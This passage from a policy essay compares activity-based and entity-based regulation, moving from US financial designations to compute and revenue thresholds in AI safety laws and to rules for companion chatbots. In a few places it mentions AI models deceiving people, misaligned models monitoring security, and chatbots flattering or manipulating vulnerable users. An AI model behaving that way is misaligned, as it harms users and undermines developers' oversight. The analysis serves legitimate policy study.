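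MetLife had also argued that it was not eligible for designation. The law covers companies that get at least 85% of their revenue from financial activities or hold at least 85% of their assets in them. More than 25% of MetLife's revenue and more than 30% of its assets were foreign, and the company claimed that foreign insurance did not count, but the judge disagreed. Because meeting either threshold is enough, MetLife needed to fall below both, and a narrow reading of one phrase would have put it there without any change to its business.

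In January 2016, before the court ruled, MetLife also announced plans to separate much of its American retail business, which had roughly $240 billion of assets. It said that designation risked putting that business at a competitive disadvantage. The Federal Reserve had not yet written the standards for designated insurers, so the prospect of a heavy but unknown cost was apparently enough to influence the structure of a very large firm.

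The council ended AIG's designation in 2017 and Prudential's in 2018. Prudential's total assets had grown since it was designated, so a firm can also leave the scope of entity-based rules because regulators reassess it, even if it has not shrunk.

### The turn to activities and back

In December 2019 the council adopted guidance that put activities first. It would look for risky products and practices across the financial system and ask the responsible agencies to deal with them. It would consider designating a firm only in rare cases, after weighing the costs and benefits of designation and assessing how likely the firm was to get into financial trouble.

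The council itself has little power to regulate an activity. It can recommend that an agency adopt stricter standards, but the agency may decline. Its first review under the new approach, in 2020, covered the market in which investors buy home loans from lenders. Although this was a review of an activity, the council endorsed an entity-based rule, a regulator's existing proposal for tougher capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that dominate the market.

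In November 2023 FSOC reversed course and dropped the priority for activities, the cost-benefit analysis, and the assessment of how likely distress was. The change made designation easier, but no designations quickly followed. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a council of inspectors general, found that FSOC selected no company for designation between December 2019 and July 2024. Its committee on designations, which was supposed to meet every quarter, did not meet in that period. The auditors found no fault with FSOC's wider efforts, because other committees were watching for risks.

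The council proposed another reversal in March 2026. Several business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, had asked for the repeal of the 2023 guidance, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. The proposal in the Federal Register (2026) restores the priority for activities and both assessments dropped in 2023. It also defines a threat more narrowly. The 2023 wording referred to events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy, while the new wording requires impairment bad enough to inflict "severe damage" on the economy.

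The proposal also adds a step in which the council tells a company under review what it or its regulators could do to address the threat. A firm could then do what GE Capital did, but before any designation. That could remove a danger sooner and at less cost to everyone, as long as the council asks for changes that reduce the risk itself and not just the measurements that drew its attention.

The proposal was not yet final in the summer. U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the July meeting reported that work on it would continue. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of the 29 September meeting, lists votes only on a budget and some minutes.

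This history shows that an entity-based rule applied case by case is slow and easy to reverse. The council took 17 months to designate MetLife after notifying it of the review, held 12 meetings with the company and received more than 21,000 pages from it. A court overturned the decision 15 months later. The history is a poor test of which approach prevents crises, because the council designated only four firms and its activity-based work depended on agencies it could not command.

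### Whether GE Capital avoided the rule

GE Capital left the regulatory perimeter by changing itself, as a firm does in a design-around. The two questions that apply to any element of a definition, how much the firm gave up and whether the harm went away, help to show whether this was a design-around.

GE Capital gave up a great deal, which removed most of the danger the council had identified. In 2013 the council feared that money market funds holding the company's commercial paper would suffer losses and set off a run. By the end of 2015 no such fund held any. Jack Lew, the Treasury Secretary at the time, treated the company's release from designation as the system working as intended and called designation "a two-way process", as quoted in Lofchie's *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital*.

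GE Capital's lending continued under other owners. Its card business became an independent company, Synchrony, with $87 billion of assets. Goldman Sachs took over GE Capital's remaining American deposits, Wells Fargo bought large commercial lending businesses, and other assets went to investment firms and a Canadian pension investor. The council had been concerned that one very large company combined these activities and relied on short-term debt, and breaking up the company dealt with that. If the harm had come from any of the activities themselves, selling them would have moved it to other owners, some under lighter supervision.

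Some of the changes look more like a design-around. GE Capital replaced credit lines from 54 financial institutions with a single line from its parent, General Electric, which had lines with 44 institutions. The parent also guaranteed most of the subsidiary's debt. FSOC acknowledged that large institutions were still exposed indirectly and that the guarantee would help less if parent and subsidiary got into trouble together. General Electric was mainly an industrial group and almost certainly fell below the 85% threshold, so part of the risk had moved to a firm that FSOC could not designate.

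In January 2018 General Electric disclosed that GE Capital would have to put about $15 billion into old insurance businesses over seven years, and General Electric's shares lost more than half their value that year. Neither event noticeably disturbed the wider financial system. One episode in a fairly strong economy is limited evidence, but it fits the council's view that GE Capital had become much less dangerous.

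Designation's role in the decision to shrink is less certain. General Electric gave commercial reasons, including the difficulty of funding a large finance company by borrowing in the markets, favourable prices for its assets and a wish to concentrate on industry. It had begun selling assets in 2013, and from early 2015 GE Capital discussed with the council's staff how its plans would reduce the risk it posed. Designation probably influenced the scale and form of the sales, even if the company would have sold some assets anyway. On balance, the exit was the intended effect of the rule, although the way GE Capital rearranged its credit lines involved some minor avoidance.

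### How business escapes each type

The IMF (2014) used a grid of three types of firm and four activities to illustrate the two ways to avoid a rule. If a rule covers only one type of firm, an activity can move to another type. If a rule covers only one activity, firms of every type can switch to a similar activity that serves the same purpose.

#### Relabelling an activity or splitting it into steps

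American law on consumer credit requires lenders to disclose the cost of a loan if they charge for the credit or if the borrower repays in more than four instalments. The Federal Reserve added the second condition in 1969 to stop shops from hiding interest in the price of goods sold on instalments. Decades later, "buy now, pay later" companies built a popular product with exactly four payments and no interest. They earn much of their money from fees that shops pay. Since the borrower pays no interest, the missing disclosures matter less than they would for an ordinary loan, but people can still borrow more than they can repay. In 2024 the federal consumer regulator tried to apply some credit card rules to these products, but dropped the attempt the following year.

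Firms can also divide an activity so that nobody subject to the rule performs all of it. Many American states cap the interest on small loans. An online lender that wants to charge more can find the borrower, assess the application and have a bank in Utah issue the loan, then buy the loan from the bank a few days later. Federal law lets the bank charge whatever Utah permits, and Utah sets no general cap. The borrower deals with the online lender throughout and pays the higher rate. Illinois responded in 2021 by adopting tests for when to treat a company as the lender, one of which is whether it holds the predominant economic interest in the loan.

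Thiemann and Tröger (2020), in *The Case for a Normatively Charged Approach to Regulating Shadow Banking*, propose that supervisors ask a similar question about any new financial structure, namely who would bear the loss in an unlikely disaster. If a bank would bear it, supervisors should apply the rules that the bank would face for holding the same risk directly. Under this approach, the commercial paper conduits would have saved the banks that sponsored them almost no capital, because those banks had kept the risk. New structures that do transfer risk would not face the extra requirements. Supervisors may find it hard to tell who would bear the loss, because that may depend on a guarantee that few outsiders have read. Thiemann and Tröger would rely partly on lawyers, auditors and consultants to explain such arrangements to supervisors.

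#### Splitting or shrinking a firm

A company can split itself so that a rule no longer covers the business the regulator cares about. Deutsche Bank owned its American bank and a large securities business through a holding company called Taunus. In 2012 it moved the bank out of Taunus, which was then no longer a bank holding company, so new capital requirements for such companies did not apply to it. The Federal Reserve prevented this in 2014 by requiring large foreign banks to group their American subsidiaries under one company that meets the capital rules. The requirement applied to groups with at least $50 billion of American assets outside their branches, which gave banks near that threshold a reason to book more business at a branch.

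Size thresholds also affect firms that never cross them. The 2010 law imposed stricter standards on banks with at least $50 billion of assets. To use invented figures, suppose those standards cost a bank $30 million a year and it earns 1% on its assets. A bank with $49.9 billion would lose money by growing to $51 billion, because the extra $1.1 billion would earn only $11 million. Growth would pay off only if the bank could reach about $53 billion. Banks should therefore cluster just below the threshold, leaving a gap just above it.

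New York Community Bancorp, for example, told investors that it was managing its balance sheet to stay below $50 billion in assets. It reported about $48.9 billion at the end of 2016 and $49.1 billion at the end of 2017. It had also tried to move well past the threshold by buying a rival with about $15 billion in assets, but the deal collapsed in 2016. After Congress raised the threshold in May 2018, the bank grew to $51.9 billion by the end of the year.

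Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, found the same pattern across American banks, with distortions in the distribution of their sizes around the thresholds in the 2010 law. They used the amount of clustering to estimate what the rules cost. The cost was substantial but much lower than banks' own estimates, so a legislature can use clustering to check the figures that industry gives it.

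Firms may under-report their size to stay below a threshold. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found more than twice as many manufacturers with 49 employees as with 50. Later French research attributed much of this clustering to firms that under-reported their staff. Under-reporting is evasion rather than a design-around, so better auditing would address it more directly than a new definition.

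A bank with $49 billion of assets is about as dangerous as one with $51 billion, so the public gains little when a bank limits its growth to stay below a $50 billion line. Raising the line is also risky. The 2018 law reserved the strictest treatment mainly for banks with at least $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion when it failed in March 2023, and the government protected all its depositors to prevent runs on other banks.

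Congress did anticipate that large firms might give up their banks to escape the Federal Reserve's supervision. In 2008 Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies, which gave them firmer access to emergency support. Under the 2010 law, a large company that took public money in the crisis and later gave up its bank would stay under the Federal Reserve's supervision as if the council had designated it. Lawyers called this the "Hotel California" provision. A firm can still ask the council to release it. Zions, a regional banking company, won its release in September 2018 and later that month merged its holding company into its bank, which kept its own supervisor.

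### A decision table

The source of the harm should matter most in choosing between the two types, because a rule that firms cannot escape is still of little use if it constrains the wrong thing. The other considerations can conflict. For example, a practice may be easy to relabel but carried out by too many small firms to supervise individually. Borio and colleagues recommend using both types of rule where both the activity and the failure of a firm can cause serious harm. Regulators do this when they cap the size of mortgages and also require banks to hold capital. A firm that restructures to escape one rule may then remain subject to the other, though firms bear the cost of complying with both.

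| Question | Favours an activity-based rule | Favours an entity-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Where does the harm come from?** | The conduct itself, whoever engages in it | A combination of activities, or the firm's failure |
| **How many actors are there?** | Many, including small firms and newcomers | A few that the regulator can name and examine |
| **Who can observe the conduct?** | Customers, testers or other outsiders | Mainly the firm's own staff, so a supervisor needs regular access |
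| **What is easier to restructure?** | The firm, by splitting, selling or staying small | The activity, by relabelling it or dividing it into steps |

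## Applying the choice to AI safety rules

An AI rule can apply to a model, the system built around it, a use of that system, or the developer, and firms can avoid each kind of rule in a different way. Rules for systems and uses are activity-based, while rules for developers are entity-based. Rules for models are harder to classify because they regulate a product but usually identify it by the computing power its maker used to develop it.

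| Target | Example of a trigger | A likely way out |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Training took more than 10^26 operations | Train slightly less, or start from another firm's model |
| **System** | The chatbot can sustain a relationship | Change a feature, or qualify for an exemption |
| **Use** | An employer relies on the software to rank applicants | Give the software's score less weight |
| **Developer** | The firm spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Split the firm, or book the spending as something else |

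### Where a model ends and a system begins

The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models different duties from providers of high-risk systems, so applying it requires distinguishing models from systems. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched academic papers and official documents and found that existing definitions often leave this distinction unclear. They counted 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and 43 of an AI model.

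They trace much of the confusion to the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose wording the EU and others adapted. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the environment in which a system acts. By 2024 it also used "model" to mean a component of a system or almost any function that turns inputs into outputs. The OECD had deliberately left liability out of its definition of a system, but legislators have since used similar wording to decide who owes which duties.

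Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. A system adds an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. Under this test, a model includes a small set of extra trained parameters attached to it, but not a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or a database that the software searches. Safety filters are harder to place because some contain trained parameters of their own.

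A firm can therefore change what its product does without changing the model. A new system prompt may be enough to turn a neutral assistant into a flirtatious companion, and a rule that applies when a firm releases a new or modified model would not cover that change.

Where the line is drawn can also limit a remedy. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition service from billions of photographs on public websites. A settlement in the United States restricted access to its database of faces but not the separate sale of its recognition algorithm. Regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia objected to the processing of the faces itself, and Clearview can't operate there.

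### The case for covering large developers

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules for the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published the paper in July 2025. Dean Ball was a policy researcher before joining the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

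Their main target is the compute threshold, which covers a model if its training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Legislators first proposed such thresholds when about 99% of that computation went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, depended much more on later training and gave better answers when it had more computing power to work through a question. A training threshold does not count the computation a model uses when it answers. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

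DeepSeek V3, the strong open model trained on Nvidia's H800 chips, was further below the line. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in its training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 3% of the threshold.

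Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or compute used in a failed run that the developer restarted. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, they ask whether a later model built to that design should also be covered, however little compute it used. A legislature can answer such questions, but states may answer them differently, and firms can plan around each answer.

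A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would avoid the counting but give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities. Some dangers don't come from any one model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, hire a saboteur, or run dozens of small models that are dangerous only in combination.

They also think that rules on use come too late for risks such as deception, because these can arise in training and users can seldom detect them. Their other objection is that rules on use are too burdensome. Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill, would have required impact assessments from businesses whose AI systems materially affected access to jobs, loans and other services. Read literally, it might have required one from a business that posted a job advertisement on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. That example counts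 against a broad definition of "decision" rather than against use-based rules in general. The objection about training is stronger, because better drafting of a use-based rule would not solve that problem.

#### Their sample trigger

The paper's sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A firm can't avoid the rule by making its model slightly smaller, and it is easier for outsiders to follow a few companies than changes in training methods.

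The trigger still contains a functional definition. Covered research must aim, expressly or foreseeably, at models that perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and show adaptability or reasoning comparable to a typical person's. A company spending $1.1 billion could classify $150 million as product engineering. Because the definition includes foreseeable aims, the company could not exclude research just by denying its aim, but accountants would still have to divide salaries and computing bills between research and other work.

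A company could also spread the spending over several subsidiaries, because the sample text does not add up affiliates' spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to look through such structures, and that evasion would be obvious among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. But noticing evasion may not be enough to stop it. Deutsche Bank's 2012 reorganisation of its American business was obvious too, and the Federal Reserve needed a new rule to undo its effect.

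They concede that their proposal leaves out AI built for a single task, and that other types of rule have a place. They also concede that a rule for large developers may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller firms, and they offer no good answer to the risks from models behind the frontier. Even if dangerous capabilities do spread, they argue, the leading firms would need rules of their own, because their systems would pose risks that other firms' systems did not.

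### The case for function and consequence

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that regulators generally start from what an AI system is used for and what happens as a result. Software that scores loan applicants and software that screens tenants raise similar worries about fairness and explanation, so one set of rules can cover both. A general-purpose model might write both children's stories and legal documents, and the risks of those uses have little in common. The uses share technical features, such as the model's size and training compute, but these are poor guides to most harms. They argue that rules based on those features are broad in scope but shallow in substance.

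Technical triggers also encourage design-arounds, which the paper illustrates with Burk's example of the seed producers. A rule on the altered crops themselves would have applied whether they were altered with radiation, chemicals or recombinant DNA.

This argument seems to oppose the Carnegie proposal, but the two papers are closer on catastrophic harm. Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers as a last resort if all of these conditions hold:

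1. A rule on uses and effects would be impractical.
2. The harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
3. The benefits of the technical rule outweigh its costs.

They give catastrophic harm as an example, because acting after a disaster may be too late. Both papers therefore support early intervention against the gravest risks, but they differ on what should trigger it. The exception allows a compute threshold, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a poor proxy.

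Wang and colleagues also recommend looking at every step that leads to a harm. For example, someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and skill as well as information. A rule requiring suppliers to screen orders for dangerous biological material works whichever AI model the buyer consulted, and no AI developer can avoid it by redesigning a product. But such a rule would not help if a developer lost control of its own system.

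### The triggers now in law

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that combines a compute threshold with a revenue test. The EU relies mainly on compute.

| | Models covered | When heavier duties apply | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developer and affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | January 2026 |
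| **New York, RAISE Act** | Same | Same | January 2027 |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | Same | Same | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| **EU AI Act** | Presumed general-purpose above 10^23 operations if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations | August 2025 |

The state laws resemble a hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss, in which a developer is covered because of a fact about its model but many of its duties concern how the firm is run. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer, meaning anyone who trains a model above the threshold, to publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents. A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers internal governance,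 protection against the theft of unreleased models, and the developer's own use of its models. These duties address some dangers that a rule about a model's properties would miss.

Each large developer's framework must also describe how the developer decides when it has modified a model enough to require a new report. The state therefore doesn't have to define what counts as a new model, but the developer gets to set part of the threshold itself.

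Illinois added an annual audit by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as going significantly further than California and New York. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

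#### What New York gave up

New York first used a different test. The version signed in December 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing to train, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million. A large developer was one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing in total.

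On 27 March 2026, the governor signed the amendments she had negotiated, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that they brought the model definition into line with California's. Firms now face nearly the same test in all three states, which simplifies compliance. But New York dropped its distillation clause and replaced its spending measure with a revenue measure.

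The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* authorises these civil penalties only against large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but the attorney general cannot seek the penalty if they don't.

#### Europe's rule for modified models

In the EU, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model might become the provider of a new one. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that, under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The company then takes on a provider's duties, but only for its modification. The test does not apply to the original provider, whose later changes remain part of the same model.

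*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the fraction as a presumption within a case-by-case assessment of whether the model has changed significantly. That flexibility matters because compute is a weak measure of change. Sun and colleagues point out that light fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, while much heavier training may change its behaviour less.

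### A developer just under the line

Suppose a company called Alder pretrains a language model with 250 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 250 billion × 60 trillion, or 9 × 10^25 operations, which is 10% below the states' threshold. Alder then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The states also count training done after pretraining, so the total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations makes this a frontier model. At an assumed price of $1 million per 10^24 operations, the whole run costs $110 million.

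Alder could make several changes, each applied separately.

| Arrangement | American states | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Alder does all the training as planned | Covered | Covered at the higher tier |
| Alder stops pretraining at 52 trillion tokens | Escapes, at 9.8 × 10^25 operations | Covered at the higher tier |
| A sister company does the reinforcement learning | Covered in New York and Illinois; arguable in California | Covered at the higher tier |
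| Alder downloads an unrelated firm's model of 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 | Probably escapes | The original provider is covered; Alder probably is not |
| Alder distils another firm's frontier model, using 2 × 10^25 operations | Escapes | Covered at the higher tier |

The shorter run is the simplest change. Alder saves $12 million, and its model is probably only a little worse because performance tends to improve slowly as training data grows. The threshold is easy to avoid only for firms already close to it, since a company that planned to use 10^27 operations would have to give up 90% of its compute.

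California's test for a frontier developer depends on how much compute "the person" used to train the model. Read literally, this counts Alder's 9 × 10^25 operations separately from its sister company's 2 × 10^25, so neither company reached the threshold. California combines affiliates' revenue but has no such wording for compute. By contrast, New York defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", as does the version of the Illinois bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A California court might well treat the two companies as one developer, but the drafters could have settled the question by adding a few words.

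The New York wording would not help if Alder had simply downloaded an unrelated firm's model. The finished model would be above the threshold, but neither firm would have used enough compute to be its frontier developer. In the EU, Alder's compute would be 2/9 (22%) of the original model's, which is below the one-third threshold. Alder would have to use more than 3 × 10^25 operations to exceed one-third.

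The state laws don't cover the smaller, distilled model because its own training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. New York's original clause would have covered it because the computing cost $20 million, well above the clause's $5 million threshold. The EU covers it under its higher tier, which begins at 10^25 operations.

If Alder had trained the larger model itself, it would still be a frontier developer. It could keep that model for internal use and release only the small one, without having to produce a transparency report for the release. A large developer would still have to assess the risks of using the larger model internally.

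#### The revenue line

Now suppose Alder does all the training itself and had revenue of $450 million last year. A sister company earned another $120 million selling accounting software. Their combined revenue exceeds $500 million, so Alder is a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework. Moving sales from one company to the other would not change this, because the test includes affiliates' revenue.

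An independent reseller would work better. Suppose $200 million of Alder's revenue comes from subscriptions. If a reseller sells them instead and keeps 40% for handling marketing and support, Alder receives $120 million. The group's revenue drops by $80 million to $490 million, so Alder stops being a large developer the following year. Its profit may hardly change, and the same people still use the same model.

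Revenue can also be a poor measure of what a developer can build. A laboratory that raises $3 billion from investors and sells nothing has no revenue, so it would not count as large even if it trained the world's most capable model. The sample trigger in the Carnegie paper would cover that laboratory once its research spending passed $1 billion, but would not cover Alder if it spent only $400 million on research.

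Few firms are likely to go to this trouble while the main duties are to write and publish documents. Giving a reseller $80 million a year to avoid publishing a framework makes sense only if the reseller does $80 million worth of work. Illinois's audits will raise the cost of compliance in 2028, and tougher duties would raise it further. A legislature that plans to add such duties should fix the definitions first.

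From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

### Catastrophic risk

A rule for large developers is the better starting point for catastrophic risk. Much of the danger comes from how a developer's activities combine, as when a developer uses a misaligned model to train its next model or to monitor the developer's own security. Few firms work at the frontier, and they hold most of the evidence. Developers can also easily redescribe the activity by shifting computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or from training to use. The same conditions favour entity-based rules in finance.

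The strongest reason to doubt a rule that covers only the biggest spenders is that the danger may spread beyond them. If a small company can download or distil a model that helps someone make a pathogen, the rule will miss it. California's legislature found in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. DeepSeek V3's low training compute makes that risk more plausible, though the model was not known to be a catastrophic danger.

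The law would reduce the problem if it covered any group of companies that either spends above a set amount on research or trains a model above a compute threshold. Alder could not then escape by using a reseller, and the law would also cover the laboratory with no revenue. Neither test would cover a dangerous model that was cheap to develop, so the legislature would still need other safeguards, such as screening orders for biological materials.

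Firms might also limit their growth to stay below a spending threshold, as some banks did to stay below their $50 billion threshold. This seems unlikely to matter much at the frontier, because a developer that held its research budget at $990 million would probably fall behind rivals spending several times as much. A firm further back could do it without losing much ground, but the public may also have less reason to worry about that firm.

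### Companion harm

The AlienChat case from China shows why the same trigger would fail for companions. AlienChat was an app with paid subscriptions, built on another company's language model. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted its two developers of producing obscene materials for profit. They had argued that the model could already generate sexual content and that the app merely exposed this ability. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked instead at how the developers had written the system prompt, configured the safety limits and designed the interaction. The developers appealed.

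The case concerned obscenity rather than emotional dependence, but control would be divided in the same way. Developers like these could create a persona that remembers, flatters and pleads with its users without training anything. Their training compute would count as zero under every threshold in the table of current laws, and their revenue might be a tiny fraction of $500 million. The model's maker might meet the compute and revenue thresholds, but a duty to manage catastrophic risk would not require it to check every app for emotional manipulation.

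Harm from AI companions therefore calls for an activity-based rule that covers the finished system and places the duty on its operator, regardless of size. Many firms can offer such a product, and outsiders can test it by talking to it. A user's age and distress matter more than the number of computing operations behind the reply.

A size threshold would be especially damaging here. In a market with one service of three million users and 100 small apps with 20,000 users each, a law for services with at least one million users would cover 60% of users by regulating a single firm. The other two million would have no protection, and a user whom the large service turned away because of age could move to one of the small apps.

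There are good reasons to add duties for large providers, but they don't justify exempting small ones. Much AI companionship takes place on general-purpose assistants run by a few very large firms, which have the staff to study harm across millions of conversations. A rule that covered these firms because of their size would also spare the regulator an argument over whether each product is a companion. Small operators could have a short list of duties, such as a crisis protocol and limits on what their chatbots may do with children, while large ones would also have to measure and report harm.

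An app's operator also doesn't fully control how the app behaves. A model's tendency to agree with its users comes partly from training, and two people renting a model cannot retrain it. They can choose a different model, change the system prompt or add a filter. A fair law would make the operator responsible for those choices and the model's maker responsible for telling operators about weaknesses it has found. If the maker had the whole duty, an operator could claim, as AlienChat's developers did, that the fault lay in the model.

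Finally, an activity-based rule depends on a functional definition, which firms can design around. Choosing better elements for the definition makes this harder. California's capability test, for example, is harder to design around than the definition in New York's article 47. A size threshold would avoid the problem only by leaving out many of the products that cause the harm.

### How sorting the harms decides what gets regulated

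When each class of harm gets its own type of rule, whoever defines the classes has great power. The three state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident involving weapons, serious unsupervised misconduct such as a cyberattack, or a loss of control.

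Suppose a general-purpose assistant encouraged delusions in vulnerable users and 60 of them died over a year. That is more than 50 deaths, but they did not result from a single incident, and the conduct may not fit any of the listed kinds, so the developer's catastrophic risk framework would not need to cover it. If the assistant also fell outside the state's definition of a companion, or qualified for a productivity exemption, neither type of rule would apply. This would be true even if the developer were one of the largest in the world and its staff knew about the pattern.

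Classes are still useful. A law that required one framework for every harm from a general-purpose model would be shallow in the way Wang and colleagues describe, because preventing the theft of a model and protecting a lonely teenager require different work. But classes become a problem when they limit which harms a firm must look for. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring large developers to report serious patterns of harm of any kind, while keeping the detailed duties specific to each class.

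The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, as introduced, would address both harms in one statute. It would require frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and would set up a common system for reporting incidents. With one statute instead of two, a harm at a large company would be less likely to go uncovered. But the chatbot duties apply only to a "large" provider, so an app like AlienChat could still fall outside them.

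## Repairing a definition and what each repair costs

A legislature that finds a gap in a definition can widen the test, put conditions on the exemptions, let a regulator update the law, or add a general rule against avoidance. Lawmakers have used these techniques in tax, drug and employment law for decades, often burdening people they didn't mean to regulate. New York has just combined several of them in article 48, which covers far more products than article 47.

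### Turning a condition into a duty

The final bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It lists twelve "unsafe" features that an operator may not provide to a minor, or to anyone whose age it has not checked. One is asking unprompted emotional questions, which article 47 included in its definition.

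Under article 47, a companion app that stops asking the questions falls outside the law. Article 48 moves the questions from the definition to the list of prohibitions, so an operator that drops them has complied with one prohibition and still faces the other eleven. The new definition also covers only products that have all of its elements, so a firm could still escape it by removing one. But the firm would have to replace the language model with scripts, free text with menus, or conversation with single replies, and few companion apps would keep their customers after any of those changes.

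The repair is incomplete because article 48 does not change article 47. The duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis service appears only in article 47, so it still depends on the old definition. Article 48 prohibits a chatbot from promoting suicide to a child but does not require it to detect that the child is suicidal.

### The cost of broad and vague features

The first version of the bill, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), barred outputs that put flattery above the user's safety, so the state would have had to prove both the flattery and the danger. The final text bars flattery alone, which makes the clause much harder to escape but also much broader. Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, asks whether "That's a smart question" would break the law, which the text leaves unclear. Brinsa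 cites a harder example from the Future of Privacy Forum: a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that."

The prohibition applies to features that produce a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction. Suppose an operator has a million conversations a month with New York children and one in 10,000 contains a forbidden sentence. If each of those 100 conversations counts as a violation, penalties at the $25,000 maximum would total $2.5 million a month. The operator could reply that the law bans "design features", and that a stray sentence isn't one. Other states mostly require "reasonable measures", a contrast the law firm Fox Rothschild also draws. That wording is fairer to a careful operator, but the regulator then has to judge the operator's precautions as well as its chatbot's replies.

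Vague wording deters design-arounds because it raises q, the chance that a court finds a redesigned product covered. It also deters lawful conduct, because a cautious firm will remove anything that might count as a violation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum questions "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

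Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the vague language also raises First Amendment concerns, according to Brinsa. American courts have not decided whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 the federal judge hearing the Setzer family's case declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that early stage, and the case settled before a ruling on the question. If the output is protected, the bans on flattery and personal opinions look most vulnerable to challenge, because they restrict ordinary expression. The ban on sexual content for children is easier to defend. New York listed the features separately and added a severability clause so that a court could strike down the flattery ban and leave the other eleven in force.

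### Checking everyone's age

Article 48 defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. On its own, this definition would reward operators for never asking users their age. The law therefore lets an operator provide the listed features only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a covered minor. This requirement removes the advantage of not knowing, so the two provisions can work together, although the Business Council of New York State argued that they contradict each other.

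The burden falls on adults. New York's law lets operators either verify users' ages or give everyone in the state the children's version, although *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they must verify ages. If an operator chooses verification, adults must pass a check to use a chatbot that has opinions or remembers last week's bad news. They can't pass by ticking a box, because the operator may rely on a user's own word only when the user admits to being a minor. The operator must offer at least two verification methods, including one that either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

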